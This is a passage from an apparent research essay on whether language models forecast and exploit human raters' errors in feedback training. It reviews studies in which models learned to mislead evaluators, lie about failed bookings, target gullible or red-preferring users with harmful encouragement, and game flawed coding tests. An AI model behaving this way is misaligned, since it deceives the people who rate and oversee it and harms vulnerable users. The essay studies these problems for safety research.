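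Forecasting attitude change differs from exploiting a rater, because a rater can be wrong, whereas there is no correct opinion about charging drivers. To exploit a rater, a model must know what a hurried reader overlooks, and a model that accurately forecasts the effects of leaflets may not know that. It may, however, have the advantage of knowing which answer is right.

### How often models agree with raters

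Researchers often use language models as judges in place of people and check how often the models agree with human judges. They usually ask the model which answer is better, not which one people will prefer, so these tests measure forecasting only indirectly.

The best recent scores for agreement with human raters are between about 65% and 75%. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority 75.3% of the time, but Claude-4-Sonnet only 50.0%. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people preferred one of two answers in 57 comparisons and called another 39 ties. A model's correctness scores favoured the same answer in 41 of the 57 (72%). In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 779 users submitted their own data and voted on pairs of finished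 analyses. Three models that judged a sample of 500 pairs agreed with the users 66% to 67% of the time.

Scores are lower for matters of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 models on people's preferences between pieces of writing, and the models were right 53.9% of the time on average. Reward models, which developers train to imitate raters, reached 58.2%.

Scoring a model against the majority's judgement can also make it look better than it is. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. The model agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. But on average only 65% of people were in the majority, so the model would agree with a randomly chosen person about 57% of the time (0.72 × 0.65 + 0.28 × 0.35), about as often as another person would. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*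 (2026) reports a similar problem with judgements of code summaries. When the human raters disagree, comparing models with the raters' pooled verdict often makes the models seem at least as good as people.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to testing a real forecast. GPT-5.2 received a user's question, some remembered details about the user and two answers, and predicted which answer the user would prefer. It was right in 58.1% of 291 pairs. Always predicting the more common choice would have been right in 55.0%, so its advantage could be chance. It also overestimated how often people would prefer the answer that used the remembered details, predicting that choice in 67.2% of pairs when people made it in 45.0%.

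### Cases where people may be wrong

Sun and colleagues come closest to isolating human errors. In 37 of their 500 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had the better charts and the other was more correct. The three models picked the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while the users picked it in 40.5%.

The users picked the less correct report 59.5% of the time, which is above the 50% that exploitation requires. But with only 37 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 74%. The judges also decided which report was more correct, and the users may sometimes have been right when they disagreed. Nobody asked the judges to predict the votes, so a model that preferred the more correct report may still have been able to predict that users would favor charts.

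Formatting may also sway human raters. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair using markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). They preferred the markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, but 60 verdicts are too few to show that people prefer markdown. Four of the five models tested preferred it more strongly than the two people did. If one of those four models assumed that raters shared its preference, it would overestimate how much formatting sways them.

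None of these studies had a model forecast where raters would go wrong.

### A small edge, repeated many times

Models' forecasts are arguably already accurate enough to exploit human raters, because feedback training involves a huge number of comparisons. A style that wins 55 of 100 comparisons may just have been lucky, but luck would practically never produce 5,500 wins in 10,000. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer. It doesn't need any, though, because many raters share the same weaknesses, such as a lack of time.

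The votes on data analyses suggest that a model might need to know little about raters to exploit them. To win more of the 37 disputed pairs, it would only have to know that users often favour good charts over correct statistics and notice when the two conflict, rather than forecast each vote. The judges apparently could notice such conflicts. Across all 2,038 votes, a report's odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.68 for each standard deviation by which it had more figures than its rival, after allowing for which models wrote the reports and for eight other features. But figures often make a report better, so this preference isn't necessarily an error.

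An edge adds up over many comparisons only if the model's belief about raters is correct. If a model acted on GPT-5.2's apparent belief that people like answers built on remembered details, it would lose 55% of the comparisons where it did so, however many there were. One small, correct belief would therefore be enough to exploit raters through repetition, but models may not have such beliefs before training.

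### Too blunt to be useful

The opposite view is that the forecasts are too poor to help anyone exploit human raters. Prompted models are weak at telling similar messages apart, overestimate the effects of messages, misread cues such as question headlines, and barely predict how individuals will respond.

Exaggeration and poor forecasts for individuals matter little here, since the model only has to rank answers and usually doesn't know who is rating. A bigger obstacle is that models are poor at telling better answers from worse ones. A pair accuracy of 53.9%, the average for writing, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12. By the selection formula, a model choosing among its own drafts would get about 12% of the gain that perfect forecasts would bring. This rough figure is probably too low, because inconsistent raters lower any forecaster's measured accuracy.

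Inconsistent raters may explain much of the poor score for writing. The reward models did only 4 points better than the prompted models, whereas training on clicks raised a small model's accuracy on headlines by more than 30 points. If even specialised models can't predict these preferences well, the preferences may follow few consistent patterns. A style that raters prefer only slightly more than half the time is hard to exploit in any single comparison.

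Poor forecasts wouldn't keep raters safe in any case, because the model in training also gets their verdicts.

### Learning from the reward alone

A hypothetical model writes some answers in a sound style and others in a flawed style, such as one that sounds more certain than the evidence allows. Raters prefer the flawed style in 55% of comparisons between the two, but the model has no information about this preference. In each round, the model writes many pairs of answers, and raters pick the winner of each pair. The next version uses each style as often as it appeared among the winning answers.

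If the flawed style has a share p of all answers, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the pairs contain one answer in each style. The flawed answer wins 55% of those pairs instead of 50%, so

new share = p + 0.05 × 2p(1 − p)

Starting from 10%, the share rises to 10.9% after one round. Later rounds build on this:

| Share at the start | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds | After 60 rounds | First round above 50% |
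|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 86% | 98% | 23 |
| 1% | 6% | 32% | 78% | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 4% | 24% | 72 |

In this example, a forecast can help only by making the model use the style more often at the start. A model that correctly predicts that raters will like the style, and so starts by using it 10% of the time instead of 1%, reaches 50% about 25 rounds sooner. Training can't reinforce the style if the model never uses it. Forecasts would then affect how soon exploitation appears and which flaws it involves, but most flaws that the model already shows occasionally would spread without them.

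The example leaves out the brakes that developers apply. They usually penalise a model for moving far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens then, with sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief) as the flaw. The ideal result of such training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

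where a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the standard model of pairwise choices, a 55% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.2. If all answers in the same style earn the same reward, a β of 1 raises the flawed style from 10% to only 12% of answers. A β of 10 raises it to 45%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases a flaw if answers with that flaw are already overrepresented among the model's high-reward answers. This does not require the model to forecast anything. The increase is small if the model almost never showed the flaw before training. In their experiments, the reward often favoured agreement over correction, which made behaviour drift in every configuration they tried.

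### What happened when researchers trained models on feedback

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for feedback training.) They used two models with about 7 billion weights each, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. The reward for question answering came from one of two reward models, a general one trained on votes from a public chatbot-comparison site or one trained on judgements of similar arguments. The reward for programming came from passing two easy tests, which stood in for a hurried human check.

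The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Share of wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
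| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The answers barely became more correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect rewards seem to have caused the problem. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the models' training than before.

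The study doesn't establish whether the models drew on prior knowledge, because nobody asked them beforehand what would convince an evaluator. The programming model seems more likely to have discovered what worked during training. It learned to pass two easy tests, and its wrong programs then also passed tests the evaluators wrote, which it had never seen. The question-answering result is harder to interpret because that model had first learned to imitate human arguments and may already have picked up something about what convinces people.

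Williams and colleagues studied users instead of paid raters, and simulated them with other language models. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these users' approval in settings such as booking tickets and giving personal advice. Within a few rounds, it had learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage harmful plans. In one setting where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and treat the rest properly.

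The profiles of those users said they were gullible or overdependent, and a model could know from text what that implies. So the researchers ran a version in which the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The users who rewarded harmful encouragement liked red, and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones. It could not have learned that connection from text, so it must have found it in the feedback. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful, in which case its general knowledge delayed the exploitation.

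A year later, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot at Meta on the reactions of real users. They first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. The model was therefore good at predicting which version users would like, but that is easier than predicting which of two replies to the same question they would prefer.

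They then trained new versions of the chatbot to score well on predicted hearts as well as on helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate at which users gave them by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The larger weight also lowered the helpfulness scores more. The chatbot became more bubbly, and when training put too much weight on hearts, it began adding repetitive, affectionate goodbyes. Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to score goodbyes highly, and the chatbot then learned to add them because they raised its reward. This again looks like discovery, with the reward coming from a forecaster trained on outcomes.

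### Evidence from automatic graders

Much of the newer work replaces human raters with automatic graders. This makes it less relevant to human weaknesses, but some of it tests prior knowledge more directly.

In a project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave models false beliefs about what their grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader likes one coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows its beliefs about the grader.

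The researchers did this at several stages of one OpenAI training run, all before any safety training. Later stages sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while the gaps between the other authorities stayed small. The model's honesty changed in a similar way. What it believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept a promise far more in late versions than in early ones.

This is the best evidence that training can make a model use its beliefs about whoever scores it. It weakens the argument that prior knowledge hardly matters, because a model with accurate beliefs about raters could become more likely to act on them as training continues. But the researchers supplied the beliefs and used an automatic grader, so the experiment doesn't show that any model has learned accurate beliefs about human raters from text.

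In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model took 164 training steps to start regularly exploiting a flawed coding reward. The researchers later trained it for 80 steps with a correct reward, which nearly stopped the exploitation. When they brought the flawed reward back, the model took only 22 steps to start exploiting it regularly again. Knowing the trick made it more than seven times faster, though it had learned the trick through earlier training on the flawed reward, not from text.

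*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a base model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would have known about cheating without the hints.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested the assumption behind the 55% example, that a flaw spreads sooner if it is more common at the start. They trained small models on programming problems whose tests had a loophole, in 325 runs, and recorded when at least half of the answers exploited it. A model that exploited the loophole more often before training could still take much longer to reach that point. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem, the learning rate and chance. In one setting, blatant cheating became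 dominant even though it was much rarer at first than other wrong answers that passed the visible tests.

Starting frequency is therefore only a rough guide to what a model will exploit, and the delays in the 55% example shouldn't be taken as predictions. Exploitation began earlier when the model generated more answers per problem, probably because it found rare tricks sooner. This suggests that a model can make up for missing knowledge by trying more answers.

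### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured what a model knew about its raters' errors and then checked whether it exploited those errors first. An experiment could do so in four steps:

1. Choose tasks with known right answers and list about 40 kinds of flaw, such as false certainty or needless length.
2. Have a base model forecast how often raters will prefer an answer with each flaw to a sound one, and register the forecasts.
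3. Measure the true rates with human raters, and record how often the model already shows each flaw.
4. Train the model on feedback from the same group of raters, and record when each flaw becomes common.

If prior knowledge matters, the flaws whose success the model forecast best should spread first. The researchers would have to compare flaws that raters reward about equally and that were about equally common at the start, because the flaws a model learned most about from text may also be the ones it shows most often. They would also have to write the questions in a form that a base model can complete.

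Højmark and colleagues' method would strengthen the test. Researchers could give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about which flaws raters fall for, then train both on feedback from the same raters. If both copies took up the same flaws at the same pace, their prior beliefs would hardly matter. If each copy first took up the flaws it expected raters to fall for, those beliefs would matter, and the time the copies took to converge would show how quickly feedback overrides them.

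No published study appears to have done this with human raters. It would be expensive, partly because training runs vary so much. Deng and colleagues ranked eight ways of training by how soon exploitation took over, using five runs of each. When they repeated the ranking with five more runs of each, its average correlation with the first was only 0.67. With a single run per copy, one flaw could easily spread before another by chance.
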